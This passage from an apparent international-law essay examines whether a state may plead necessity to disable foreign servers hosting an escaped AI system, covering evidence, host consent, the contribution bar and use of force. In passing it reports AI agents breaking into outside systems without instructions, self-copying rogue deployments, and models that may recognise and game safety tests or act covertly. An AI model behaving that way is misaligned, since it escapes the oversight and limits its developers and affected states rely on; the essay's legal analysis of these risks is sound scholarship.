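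The panel considered necessity easier to invoke in practice than countermeasures, for which Japan would have to prove that the other state had committed an earlier wrong and that Japan's response was proportionate. Because attackers' infrastructure might be in third countries, and attackers often hijack ordinary users' devices, the panel recommended cooperating with the countries concerned. It also asked the government to plan for mistakes, such as disabling an unrelated server or breaking a server while deleting malware from it.

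Yamaguchi still expects Japan to have trouble establishing necessity. It would have to prove that disabling a server was the only way to protect itself, and it might have been able to block the traffic or repair the weakness in its own systems instead.

Japan's parliament passed the enabling laws in May 2025. An independent committee must approve each operation in advance or, if there is no time, review it afterwards. If the machine is abroad, the police or armed forces must first consult Japan's foreign minister. Yamaguchi also describes a duty to notify the machine's administrator. These checks may prevent careless operations, but they do not give the host government a say.

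The powers took effect on 1 October 2026, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). Japanese police and soldiers may now enter an attacking server and neutralise it before it causes damage. A senior figure in the administration compared this to the ability to strike enemy bases. Ziegler's *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* (2026) reports that the government said again later that month that it intended to disable computers used in attacks.

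This law is not a plea of necessity, and Japan may be able to act under it without making one. The government told parliament that it did not expect operations to cause physical damage or stop servers from performing their normal functions. If Japan only deletes malware, it can argue that the effects are too slight to violate sovereignty. A would find that harder to argue after wiping the disks.

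### What does silence prove?

The eight statements are evidence of what governments accept as law, but the operations add little because no government defended them on grounds of necessity. State A cannot treat an unexplained operation as a precedent for the plea just because the plea might have applied.

A government may say nothing because it wants to keep its methods secret, because the host agreed in private, or because it believes it has breached no obligation. In *越境サイバー行動により生じる主権侵害の評価基準*, Yamaguchi explains that the dispute over what violates sovereignty affects how governments judge cyber espionage, remote police searches across borders and the disabling of attackers' servers. A government that regards operations with minimal effects as lawful would see no need to plead necessity after deleting a few malicious files abroad.

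The host's silence is just as ambiguous. H cannot object to an operation it has not noticed. If it does notice, it may say nothing to avoid admitting that a dangerous system was running in its data centres, or because it is relieved that the system has gone. Silence for any of these reasons does not amount to agreement that the operation was lawful. It would be better evidence of agreement if A had publicly explained its legal ground and H, knowing the facts, had not objected.

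Silence does not prove that states reject the plea, either. Necessity is meant for rare emergencies, so a lack of cases is partly to be expected. Yamaguchi recommends that Japan publish its reasons and legal assessment when it acts against a foreign state's agencies. If governments did the same for operations on uninvolved states' servers, host states could respond, and their replies would be much better evidence of the law than silence.

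### Necessity and AI systems out of control

None of the eight national statements mentions AI. Seven date from 2022 or earlier and mainly concern hostile operations by states and human hackers. The 2026 incidents described earlier did not fill this gap, because none required a state to justify disabling machines in another.

A would therefore have to argue from general principles. The Dutch position is the most useful because it depends on the damage and does not require A to identify who caused it. The German position also covers attacks of uncertain origin, but Germany expects the victim to keep looking for the responsible party. If the system escaped by accident and now acts for nobody, there may be no such party behind the attack. A could still investigate who built the system and how it escaped, which would help A explain the danger even if it found no attacker.

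H can also rely on the national positions. Every government that described its conditions in any detail presented necessity as exceptional, and none suggested that a danger from AI should relax those conditions. If A invokes these statements against H, A will have to meet the conditions they set.

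## What must the acting state show about the danger and about the host?

In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, Hungary failed to persuade the International Court of Justice that it had faced a grave and imminent peril when it stopped work on the Danube dams in 1989. Hungary argued that the project would destroy wildlife on the river plain and endanger Budapest's drinking water. The Court readily accepted that a state has an essential interest in its natural environment, but it found that Hungary had not proved the danger and had other ways of dealing with it. A could fail on the same two points.

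### What counts as a grave and imminent peril

Hungary did not have to wait for the wells to run dry, because a peril is a risk rather than damage that has already happened. But the Court required the peril to be "duly established at the relevant point in time". In 1989 Hungary had repeatedly expressed uncertainty about the project's effects and asked for new studies. The Court held that this uncertainty, however serious, could not by itself prove that a peril existed.

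The Court then considered each danger in turn. Hungary feared that the reservoir above the Nagymaros dam would spoil the water, but that harm would have come slowly. It would also have depended on how the power plant ran, and the two states had not yet settled the operating rules. The threat to Budapest's wells looked more pressing, but dredging for building materials had already deepened the riverbed there before 1980, so the project was not the only cause. Upstream at Gabčíkovo, Hungary's Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction. The Court took this to show that nobody had yet established a peril. It never decided which side had the better science, because Hungary's evidence was insufficient either way.

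According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, a danger is grave only if the harm is objectively likely or already under way, and is severe enough to affect the essential interest fundamentally. The Tallinn Manual's experts gave the examples of destroying the interest or making it largely dysfunctional. Germany would lower the threshold as the interest becomes more important to the state's basic functioning. On this view, a fairly modest disruption of emergency care in A might be grave enough, while weeks of trouble with the hospitals' billing software would not be.

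### An attack under way and an idle system

In the hypothetical case the AI system is already interfering with A's grid and hospitals, which makes the peril easier to prove. Arimatsu and Schmitt think it would make no sense to deny the plea to a state that wants to limit harm already in progress, and the Tallinn experts agreed, although the International Law Commission wrote that in cases of necessity the peril will by definition not yet have occurred. A must still show that the interference will continue or get worse, because a blackout last week from a fault that A's engineers have since repaired is not a present peril.

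Suppose the system sits on H's servers and has attacked nobody. A's position is close to Hungary's on the reservoir, because the harm depends on how the system will behave later. A may be able to show that the system could shut down a power grid, but it would also have to show that an attack is close or certain to come eventually. It is hard to see how anyone could prove either about a system whose aims nobody knows.

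Schaller's *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* describes the legal scholar Caroline Foster's suggestion that imminence be read more generously when the doubt is scientific, for example about whether a chemical will cause damage, than when it concerns what a person will decide to do. An AI system fits neither category well, because researchers can study its behaviour as they would a chemical's, but it also chooses its actions in response to events. Schaller opposes extending the generous reading to unfamiliar computer code, because doing so could seriously increase the risk of escalation. The same caution is right for an idle AI system. Almost any capable model could do harm under some conditions, so a generous reading would expose every country with large data centres to claims of necessity.

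A has a better argument if it is about to lose its only chance to act. The Tallinn experts would accept that as imminence. Arimatsu and Schmitt give the example of a state that has reliable intelligence that a hostile operation will seriously harm an essential interest, and reasonable grounds to think that the chance to prevent it will not return. A would need both the intelligence and the grounds. With logs showing that the system is about to copy itself out of H, A could prove that the system will soon be harder to stop, but not that it will attack anyone.

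### How good is the evidence about AI systems?

The best evidence is harm the system has already done. Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A's engineers could produce the commands that reached the substations, the times the hospital networks failed, and the records that connect both to machines in H.

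People can miss things even in their own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as severe. A would have far less to work with, since most of the relevant records are in H and belong to private companies.

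These incidents also show that an intrusion reveals little about what a system will do next. The models had information that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Article 25 does not require A to prove hostile intentions, but A needs some account of what the system is trying to do if it wants to argue that the attacks will spread from its hospitals to its water supply.

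Such an account would probably rest on capability tests and safety assessments, which are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was also fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could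 have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

A bears the burden of proving that a peril exists, so it cannot rely on this review to show that advanced AI models are a grave danger. The reviewers found only that the evidence could not rule misalignment out. A regulator at home might reasonably stop a developer from using a model because nobody can show that it is safe, but A cannot enter another state's data centres on that ground, just as Hungary could not abandon a treaty because scientists wanted five more years of data.

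Experts with good access can also disagree about where the danger begins. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a developer and its reviewer can disagree about a threshold the developer wrote, A's and H's experts will probably have less information and disagree more.

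Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good results on companies' tests may only mean that the models learned in training to game them. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may be better at acting covertly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A test from six months ago may therefore understate what a newer system can do. A would need D's help even to learn which model it was dealing with.

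A may still be able to prove the peril, because the Commission accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A could use the attack records to show what the system has done. To indicate how much worse the harm could get, A could add D's tests of the same model and ask an independent laboratory to reproduce the attack on a copy of the grid's control software.

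Evidence can also change after A has acted. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the intrusions by OpenAI's agents turned out in August to be much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and Soares are not neutral observers, since their book of the same name argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. If A acts on thin evidence and later discoveries confirm the danger, the plea may still fail, because the Court asked what Hungary had established when it stopped work. The same rule protects A if a danger that looked real on good evidence turns out to have been smaller.

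### What A could do at home

A also has to show that disabling the servers was the only way to protect its grid and hospitals. Hungary failed this test too, because the Court found that it could have discharged gravel into the river below the dam to make up for erosion, and treated river water to supply Budapest. Treatment would clearly have been more expensive, but that did not change the Court's conclusion. At Gabčíkovo, Hungary could have used a dam on its own territory to control some of the flow.

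Other courts and tribunals have been at least as strict. Lahmann describes several cases in which a state could not show that it had only one option. In 2004 the ICJ was not convinced that building a barrier along the chosen route through occupied Palestinian territory was Israel's only way to protect itself. An investment tribunal rejected Argentina's necessity plea over its financial crisis of around 2001, saying there are always many ways to respond to such events. Critics reply that a tribunal that already knows how a crisis ended will nearly always find something else the state could have tried.

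For A, the alternatives include taking the grid's control systems off the internet, running substations by hand, repairing the weakness that let the AI system in, and restoring the hospitals' networks from backups. A must try these first, unless they would fail to protect patients. If surgeons can work from paper records for a day but not a fortnight, A has a day to find another alternative.

Lahmann suggests that states write emergency plans in advance, with steps ordered from least to most intrusive. A state that openly followed such a plan would get the benefit of the doubt, even if it later turned out that a milder step would have worked. This is a sensible way to deal with hindsight, but no court has adopted it. A badly designed plan, such as one whose second step is to wipe foreign machines, should not earn A any credit.

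### Consent under Article 20

The most obvious alternative is to ask H for help. A blameless host has no stake in the attack and good reason to want the system off its territory, so it is more likely to help than almost any other host. This makes necessity harder to plead against blameless hosts, even though that is where it seems most useful. Lahmann would normally require A to notify the host before doing anything intrusive, unless there are strong indications that a call for help would be futile or counterproductive. In 2021 a UN group of governmental experts also recommended that an affected state notify the state from which malicious activity comes. The group added that acknowledging the notice does not imply agreement with its contents.

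If H consents to A's operation, A can rely on Article 20 and does not need to plead necessity. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, H must give its consent freely and clearly, and must actually express it, so A cannot argue that H would have agreed if asked. H must also consent before or during the operation, because later approval only waives H's claim. Consent covers only what H agreed to. In the Commission's example, permission for another state's commercial flights does not cover planes carrying its troops. Similarly, H's permission to disconnect twelve named machines would not let A's engineers look through the rest of the data centre.

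The consent must come from someone who can speak for H, which the hosting company cannot do. But the company can switch off its own machines. If A sends it the evidence and it disconnects the customer under its ordinary terms of service, the attack may stop without any foreign official accessing a server in H. A would therefore have trouble explaining why it never contacted the company. This route is less useful for machines that the system broke into, since their owners may be hard to find.

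### Six replies from the host

Suppose A has sent H's government the addresses, the traffic logs and a request for help. Which legal ground A can still invoke depends on the government's answer.

| H's reply | Is acting alone still the only way? | Legal ground left to A |
|---|---|---|
| It shuts the servers down | No | None, and A needs none |
| It lets A act | No, because A now has permission | Consent |
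| It does not answer in time | Probably, if A made a real attempt | Necessity |
| It is willing but unable to act | Only if H also declines help, or help would come too late | Consent if H accepts A's help, otherwise necessity |
| It disputes the evidence | Perhaps, depending on the proof and the time left | Necessity, at A's own risk |
| It refuses | Possibly, if A has no other remedy | Countermeasures if the refusal breaches a binding duty, otherwise necessity |

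**H shuts the servers down.** Arimatsu and Schmitt say that a victim state cannot plead necessity if the host is willing and able to stop the operation, even if the victim has better technology. A has no ground for going in just because it thinks its own engineers would do a cleaner job or wants to copy the system's files before they disappear. If H misses some of the machines, A should tell H and ask again.

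If H lets A act, A should get the permission in writing, with a list of machines, a time limit and the methods it may use. If the operation needs more than H agreed to, A has to ask H again. It can rely on necessity for the extra steps only if there is no time to ask. Consent that A obtained by threatening to cut off H's electricity would be invalid, because H would not have given it freely.

**It does not answer in time.** This is A's strongest case for necessity. A must show that it tried channels likely to work, such as H's national cyber-incident team and its embassy, and that the harm would have occurred before H replied. Alert channels between governments would make such attempts quicker and easier to prove. If A claims that a warning would have backfired because the AI system was reading H's official email, it would need evidence, and it could still have sent an ambassador to the ministry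 in person.

**It is willing but unable to act.** In most cases H will accept A's help, and its consent covers the operation. The case is harder if H wants to deal with the system by itself but cannot. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, such a host need not accept help from the victim or anyone else. H therefore stays blameless while A's hospitals keep failing, and necessity is the only plea left to A. A must first consider whether a third state could help. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a feasible and lawful offer of help rules out the plea, while a minority would have looked only at what the victim state could do by itself. The majority view fits the words "only way" better. If H distrusts A but would accept engineers from a neutral neighbour, A should let the neighbour try if the engineers can arrive in time.

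The host may dispute the evidence, saying that the traffic comes from a legitimate customer or that its machines only relay commands from elsewhere. It may be right, and a host that doubts thin evidence in good faith is hardly at fault. The acting state can share more logs, offer a joint examination or propose a neutral laboratory. If it withholds its best evidence to protect its intelligence sources, it will have less to show a court later. The International Court of Justice held it against Hungary that ongoing talks might have led to changes in the project, but those talks could run for months because the harm was years away. An acting state whose grid will fail within the hour may act while the host is still asking questions, but it does so at its own risk.

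If the host refuses to cooperate and its refusal breaches a binding duty of due diligence, the acting state can consider countermeasures. Otherwise it is left with necessity. A refusal rules out the host's cooperation as an alternative, but it does not prove that the danger is grave, and any remedies the acting state has at home still count against the plea. If the host refuses because the same machines run one of its own emergency services, interfering with them may cause the kind of harm that defeats a plea of necessity.

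### If copies run in forty states

An AI system that can copy itself may run in many countries, and disabling the servers in H might then achieve nothing. Article 25 requires the act to be the only way "to safeguard" the interest, and an act that would not protect the interest can hardly meet that requirement. There is no agreed threshold for how likely the operation must be to succeed. Arimatsu and Schmitt would not require certainty, but they consider a mere prospect of success too little when the target may have nothing to do with the attack. They would ask what a reasonable state would do in the circumstances.

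Suppose a system has one copy in each of forty states. If every copy can attack the grid by itself, wiping the one in H leaves thirty-nine others, and the plea should fail. If the attack needs all of them and each contributes equally, losing H's copy weakens it by 2.5 per cent, which is unlikely to keep a hospital running. But if the copy in H sends the commands to A's substations while the others are idle, disabling it may stop the blackout tonight. That could be enough even if another copy takes over next week, since A will have had time to disconnect the substations. A should therefore be precise about what it is protecting, because it can more easily prove that an operation in H will keep the hospitals running until morning than that it will end the threat from the system.

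A might also plan to act against all forty copies at once. No single shutdown would be enough, so a court that examined each one separately would find that none was the only way to avert the danger. Paddeu and Waibel have criticised investment tribunals for reasoning this way about economic crises, which governments can tackle only with a package of measures. Lahmann thinks the criticism applies less to cyber incidents, because they usually have a single source. A system with forty copies is an exception, so a court should assess the plan as a whole.

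Even when the plan is judged as a whole, A needs a separate ground for acting in each host state, because one state's consent does not affect another's rights. Most blameless hosts would probably help. If thirty-nine agree to disconnect their machines at the same hour and H cannot be reached, A's case against H becomes much stronger, because the copy in H could spread back to the other thirty-nine. If A has asked none of them, the operation in H looks merely symbolic, since the copies elsewhere would remain.

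A would also have to know how many copies there are. Anthropic missed one incident when it searched its own transcripts, and a count of hidden copies on other people's machines would be much less reliable. How well the copies survive attempts to remove them also matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate without their developer's permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises the core finding as that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. That would favour A, because a fragile system may not recover from losing its servers in H. But the study concerned agents inside the companies that built them, and models have improved quickly since.

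### A hospital on the same servers

Suppose that a hospital in H keeps its patient records and drug orders on machines that the system has broken into. The hospital has 300 beds, and A's grid serves ten million people. As Arimatsu and Schmitt read Article 25, the plea fails if A's response would seriously impair an essential interest of H, even if A faces a far greater danger. If it is unclear whether the impairment would be serious, they would treat it as serious. The Commission calls for a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, which sounds more like weighing them, but the text of the article makes serious impairment a separate bar. A could argue that one hospital is not an essential interest of the whole state. H would answer that emergency care is, especially if the nearest alternative is three hours away. A would do better to avoid the argument by disabling only the rented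 machines, or by waiting until the hospital has switched to a backup. If neither is possible and patients in H would probably die, A cannot rely on necessity, however many people in A are without power.

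## Which states may plead necessity, and can the AI system's state of origin?

Even if A proves the danger and shows that it had no other way to stop it, A can still lose the plea because of its own past conduct. Article 25(2)(b) rules out necessity if the state that pleads it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". This bar matters most when A is also D, the state of origin. This is a realistic case, because the states best able to disable an AI system are often those whose companies built it. Their engineers may have a copy of the model to test a shutdown on before they try it in H.

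### The contribution bar

Diamond (2021) explains in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution* that the bar reflects the general principle that nobody should benefit from their own wrong. The bar also gives states a reason to be careful, since a government that causes an emergency cannot use it as a defence. Lahmann reports that governments resisted the bar while the International Law Commission was drafting it. They doubted that it was part of customary law, and some pointed out that a state nearly always contributes to its own emergencies. The Commission kept the bar but confined it to substantial contributions, not incidental ones.

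Even with that limit, the bar is stricter than the equivalent rule for force majeure and distress. A state loses those pleas only if the situation is "due" to its conduct, alone or with other factors. The Commission chose broader wording for necessity to confine that plea more narrowly.

In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the ICJ held that Hungary had "helped, by act or omission" to bring about the situation it complained of. According to Diamond, the Court relied on Hungary's knowledge of the environmental risks when it signed the treaty in 1977, and on its decision to speed up construction shortly before abandoning it. Hungary denied that anyone had properly considered those risks, and Diamond finds the link between the facts and the legal test unclear. Neither signing a treaty nor speeding up construction is unlawful, so a state can apparently contribute to an emergency without breaking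 any rule.

When foreign investors sued Argentina over its economic crisis, tribunals disagreed about whether Argentina had contributed to the crisis, which would bar it from pleading necessity. Two found that it had not, while several others found that years of its own economic policy had contributed. Tribunals also disagreed about whether contribution requires fault. The Urbaser tribunal asked whether Argentina must have known that its policies would lead to a crisis, whereas the Impregilo tribunal thought it enough that the crisis followed from them.

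### Four degrees of involvement

Suppose an AI system escapes from a laboratory in state A, occupies servers in state H and attacks A's own grid. Whether A contributed to the situation depends on what its government did.

If A's defence ministry trained the system, the ministry's conduct counts as A's own, and A can hardly call its role incidental when the system would not exist without it. A might answer that its laboratory took every reasonable precaution and that nobody could have foreseen the escape. That answer would help only if the bar on pleading necessity requires fault. It has also been harder to argue since the incidents of 2026, when companies' agents broke into outside systems without instructions.

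**A funded or licensed the project.** Funding a private group does not make the group's conduct attributable to the state, but the funding is the state's own act. A tax credit open to every software company is a peripheral contribution, while a contract that paid for most of the training is a substantial one, particularly if A asked for the abilities that later made the system dangerous.

If A granted a licence, much depends on what the regulator knew. If the developer hid its failed containment tests, A can say that the developer deceived it. If the regulator saw the results and waived the requirement so that the developer could meet a launch date, A's position resembles that of Hungary, which knew the risks and sped up the work anyway.

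**A failed to regulate the project.** The ICJ's wording covers omissions, but every government leaves many things unregulated. To identify the omissions that matter, Diamond suggests that a breach of an international obligation could be prima facie evidence of contribution, especially if the obligation exists to prevent the kind of emergency that occurred. Diamond's example is a state that ignored its treaty duties to prepare for a pandemic and then pleads necessity during one.

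No comparable treaty covers escaped AI systems. Druzin and colleagues note that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. If they are right that human rights law already requires states to regulate that risk, a government that did nothing would be in breach, and H could cite the breach as evidence of contribution. This argument is stronger against A than against a state that merely hosts servers, because the developer worked under A's laws.

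A decision not to regulate is better evidence than simple inaction. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on the safe development of the most advanced AI models. A veto of that kind shows that officials considered the danger, although it does not show that the bill would have prevented a particular escape. A would probably have to deal with that point, since it normally bears the burden of justifying its conduct. (One of the tribunals that found in Argentina's favour put the burden on the investors instead.)

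Diamond also objects that nothing limits how far back a court may look. One tribunal considered a decade of Argentine policy. Without a time limit, a country that has helped to create its AI industry by subsidising computer science for thirty years might never be able to plead necessity against an AI system. A sensible court would look for decisions about the system that escaped, or about a danger the government already knew such systems posed.

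**If A merely had the company on its soil**, the private developer's failure alone should not count as A's contribution. Article 25 refers to what "the State" has contributed, and private conduct is not normally a state's conduct. The decisions on Hungary and Argentina also depended on what their governments had done. This may seem unfair to H, whose servers suffer the same damage whether the laboratory was public or private. It could also reward a government for never inspecting its laboratories, because a government that licensed them and made a mistake would have a weaker plea. A court could reduce that advantage by treating deliberate ignorance as a failure to regulate.

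A government can also contribute to the emergency after the escape. The National Grid tribunal held against Argentina both its policies before the crisis and its conduct during it. If the developer tells A's government that the system has escaped, and the government says nothing for three weeks while the system spreads to H, A has helped to bring about the emergency even if it had nothing to do with the laboratory.

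The table shows the likely results if A did nothing more than the first column describes. These results are inferences, because no court has applied the bar to an AI system.

| A's involvement | If causing the danger is enough | If the bar also requires fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the project | No plea | No plea, unless A took proper care and could not have foreseen the escape |
| Funded or licensed it | No plea if the money or approval made a substantial difference | No plea if A also ignored a danger it knew or should have known about |
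| Failed to regulate it | Doubtful, because the effect of missing rules is hard to prove | No plea if A ignored clear warnings and rules would probably have prevented the escape |
| Merely had the company on its soil | Plea available | Plea available |

### Is poor security a contribution?

A state can also help cause an emergency even if it had nothing to do with the AI system. Suppose D is a different state, and the system entered A's grid through a flaw that the software's maker had fixed two years earlier, but nobody in A had installed the update.

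The Tallinn Manual's experts thought a state's failure to protect its own networks does not by itself rule out necessity. Lahmann finds their reasons unclear and disagrees. In 2004 the UN General Assembly called on states to adopt eleven measures for protecting critical information systems, including emergency warning networks and contingency plans. A group of governmental experts repeated the general point in 2015 as a voluntary norm. Lahmann would treat a state's compliance with these texts as one factor in deciding whether it contributed to the emergency, but does not argue that they are binding. Complete negligence should defeat the plea if it helped to cause the emergency.

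That is more convincing than the Tallinn position, which would let a government neglect its hospitals' networks for years and then break into another state's data centres to protect them. But the standard has to allow for what a state can afford. Lahmann notes that without a requirement of fault, states with fewer resources would be worse off than wealthy ones.

The negligence must also have made a difference. If the system got in through a flaw that nobody had discovered, the missing update is irrelevant. If a private company runs the grid, its carelessness is not automatically attributable to A. H would have to point to something A's government did or failed to do, such as never setting security rules for the company.

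A state's poor security matters only under the contribution bar. It does not affect whether disabling the servers was the "only way", because Lahmann would assess that as of the moment the danger became imminent, when it was too late to install missed security updates.

### Can the state of origin supply the tools?

Suppose that A had no part in causing the emergency but cannot get into the machines in H. D's military built the system and has a tool that would shut it down. Because D contributed to the emergency, it cannot plead necessity for an operation of its own, but it may be able to give A the tool.

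Lahmann discusses a similar problem in the Norwegian pipeline example, where Norway lacks the code to disable the server near Moscow and asks the United States for it. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. D's position therefore depends on whether necessity is a justification, which would make A's operation lawful, or only an excuse, which would leave D responsible for its part unless it has a legal ground of its own.

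The legal scholar Aust, whose work Lahmann discusses, would treat necessity as an excuse, along with force majeure and distress. Self-defence and countermeasures help uphold international law when someone has broken it, whereas necessity responds to an outside event. Aust therefore sees no good reason to let more states benefit from necessity. France, Britain and Japan were among the governments that wanted the Articles to separate justifications from excuses.

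The International Law Commission decided not to separate them. Its special rapporteur at the time, James Crawford, argued that a clear case of distress or even necessity may be more convincing than a marginal case of self-defence. Lahmann sees good arguments on both sides but finds the text hard to ignore, because Article 25 removes the wrongfulness of the act and Article 16 applies only to help with a wrongful act. On that reading, D may supply the tool even though D could not lawfully use it.

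Estonia and Georgia sought help from more technologically advanced countries during the cyber operations against them in 2007 and 2008. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that if such help is unlawful, a state without the necessary skills may have no response, or may describe its emergency as an armed attack so that its allies can join in self-defence. If help is lawful, they add, powerful states may be drawn into the dispute and make it worse. They would limit any help to what the requesting state allows. Few states could disable an advanced AI system alone, so most could not use the plea of necessity if help were banned.

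Helping A is different from acting for it, although Lahmann warns that the two are often hard to distinguish. D helps if it hands over code or describes a weakness in the system. If D's engineers enter the servers themselves while an official from A watches, D is acting and needs its own legal ground. If A's plea covered D's actions, a state that had lost the plea could recover it by finding an endangered ally to act as the operation's nominal sponsor. A must also meet every condition itself, so its plea would fail if D could instead provide a patch that kept the system out of A's grid.

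D could hardly avoid responsibility by claiming ignorance. Article 16 requires actual knowledge of the circumstances, and Lahmann notes that allies might therefore tell each other as little as possible. But ignorance does not protect a helper that has credible evidence of illegality and deliberately avoids learning more. In any case, D would need to know a good deal about the operation to supply a tool that worked.

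### Acting for other states or for everyone

A state with a capable cyber force may want to act even when it is not in danger. Suppose the system in H attacks the power grids of six small countries but does not attack A. Lahmann would not let A plead necessity on their behalf, because he would reserve the plea for a state that is itself in an emergency. Even the disputed case for taking countermeasures on another state's behalf requires a violator, and here there may be none. If necessity is a justification, A could still supply tools to the six governments.

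The position is less clear if the danger threatens the international community as a whole. Article 25 refers to "an essential interest" without saying whose, and the Commission's commentary includes the interests of the international community. A state that was not specially threatened could therefore argue that it acted for everyone, although Lahmann's view, taken literally, would rule this out. Judicial support for this argument is also weaker, because in 1997 the ICJ described the customary rule as protecting an essential interest of the acting state.

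Attacks on six national grids would be terrible for those countries but would probably not threaten the international community as a whole. An AI system helping someone release an engineered virus might threaten it, but the virus would also endanger A's own population, so A could rely on its own essential interest. The wider reading matters more for things that belong to no state, such as the seals that Russia tried to protect on the high seas in 1893.

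The contribution bar applies whatever interest the state wants to protect. If D caused the danger, it cannot plead necessity, even to save other countries from it.

### Should a catastrophe lift the bar?

Suppose D's military built a system that is about to cause mass deaths in dozens of countries, and only D can disable it in time. The bar exists to stop a state from benefiting from its own wrong, but most of the people who would benefit from D's operation had no part in building the system. It seems perverse for the only operation that could save them to be unlawful.

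Several writers offer support for relaxing the bar. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* quotes Robin Geiß and Henning Lahmann, who describe the question in necessity as what is needed to avert the danger, not "who or what caused the situation". Diamond considers the bar virtually impossible to satisfy in a pandemic and wants lawyers to reconsider it. Paddeu and Waibel, in *Necessity 20 Years On*, call the defence a blunt instrument that has given states no significant safety valve. Manton argues more generally that international law "must sometimes bend so that it does not break".

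When many lives are at risk, a court could relax the bar on pleading necessity by applying the test for distress. The Commission wrote that necessary life-saving measures should have priority in cases of distress, and it excluded that plea only when the danger is due to the state's own conduct. This test might help a state that had given the project a modest grant or regulated it badly. It would not help D, whose own laboratory produced the danger, so for D a court would have to remove the bar altogether.

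The best reply is that D can act without the plea. Its operation would be wrongful and D would owe H reparation, which is reasonable because D created the danger. If D saves thousands of lives by destroying a few hundred servers, it can pay for the servers. H would probably consent if D asked, since H's own people may be at risk. An endangered state could also use D's tool, if the law allows such help. D would still face possible countermeasures from H, and its officials might lose time arguing about legality, but these are small problems compared with a catastrophe.

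Supporters of the bar also say that relaxing it would encourage recklessness. This argument is less persuasive, since few governments would neglect a dangerous laboratory just because they might later raise a defence in court. *Cyberattacks against hospitals during a pandemic* (Cambridge University Press, 2020) warns more persuasively that if states resort to the exception too often, it will become normal and eventually replace the rule. The article favours a separate emergency regime for cyberspace, agreed between states. An exception for catastrophes would be open to the same objection, and the states most likely to use it would be those with the most advanced AI laboratories.

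Requiring fault before a state loses the plea would be a better change than an exception for catastrophes. Lahmann reports that Paddeu and Waibel favour this reading and that earlier drafts of the Articles mentioned fault, although the final commentary does not. A reckless government would still be unable to plead necessity, however many lives were at stake. If its laboratory had taken proper care, a government could use the plea, but it would have to open the laboratory's records to prove this.

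## What may be done to the servers, and what rights does the host keep?

Even if A has proved the danger, has no other way to stop it and had no substantial part in causing it, A may do only what is strictly necessary to protect its grid and hospitals. If deleting the AI system would stop the attack, A cannot plead necessity for wiping the machines too. Most lawyers also think necessity cannot excuse a use of force, so A needs to know which actions against the servers would count as force.

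### Five ways to stop the system

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, takes this to mean armed force, which requires a weapon of some kind. Computer code can be a weapon if it has certain effects, but states disagree about which ones.

The table ranks five possible operations roughly from least to most intrusive. The results are inferences, since no court has ruled on such an operation.

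| What A does | When it may become a use of force | Can necessity cover it, on the prevailing view? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the AI system remotely | If the deletion also disables something important in H | Usually |
| Disables the servers remotely | If the effects are comparable to those of a physical attack | Probably, for ordinary commercial machines |
| Cuts the power or cables | If it causes serious damage or stops vital services | Only if the effects are limited |
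| Raids the data centre | If the raiders cause injury or serious damage; for some lawyers, as soon as troops enter | Disputed |
| Fires a missile at it | When it strikes | No |

If A's engineers log in, stop the system's processes, erase its files and leave, states that object to all unauthorised access would call this a breach of sovereignty. The deletion would be hard to call a use of force, though. Buchan finds that states do not treat even planting attack software in another country's networks as force if the software does no harm.

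The law on disabling the servers is much less settled. Everyone accepts that a cyber operation can be force if it causes physical damage, for instance by making aircraft crash. A growing number of states, including New Zealand and Costa Rica, would also include operations that cause no physical damage if their effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. On this view, wiping data or stopping machines from working can be force.

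Lawyers also disagree about whether minor force counts. Some think Article 2(4) covers all force. Buchan would require serious effects, because a breach has grave legal consequences and a low threshold would trivialise the rule. The African Union's factors for judging seriousness include an attack's duration, the nature and location of its targets, the weapons used and the damage done. Disabling a rack of rented servers for a day would probably fall below Buchan's threshold, but disabling the computers that dispatch H's ambulances could well exceed it.

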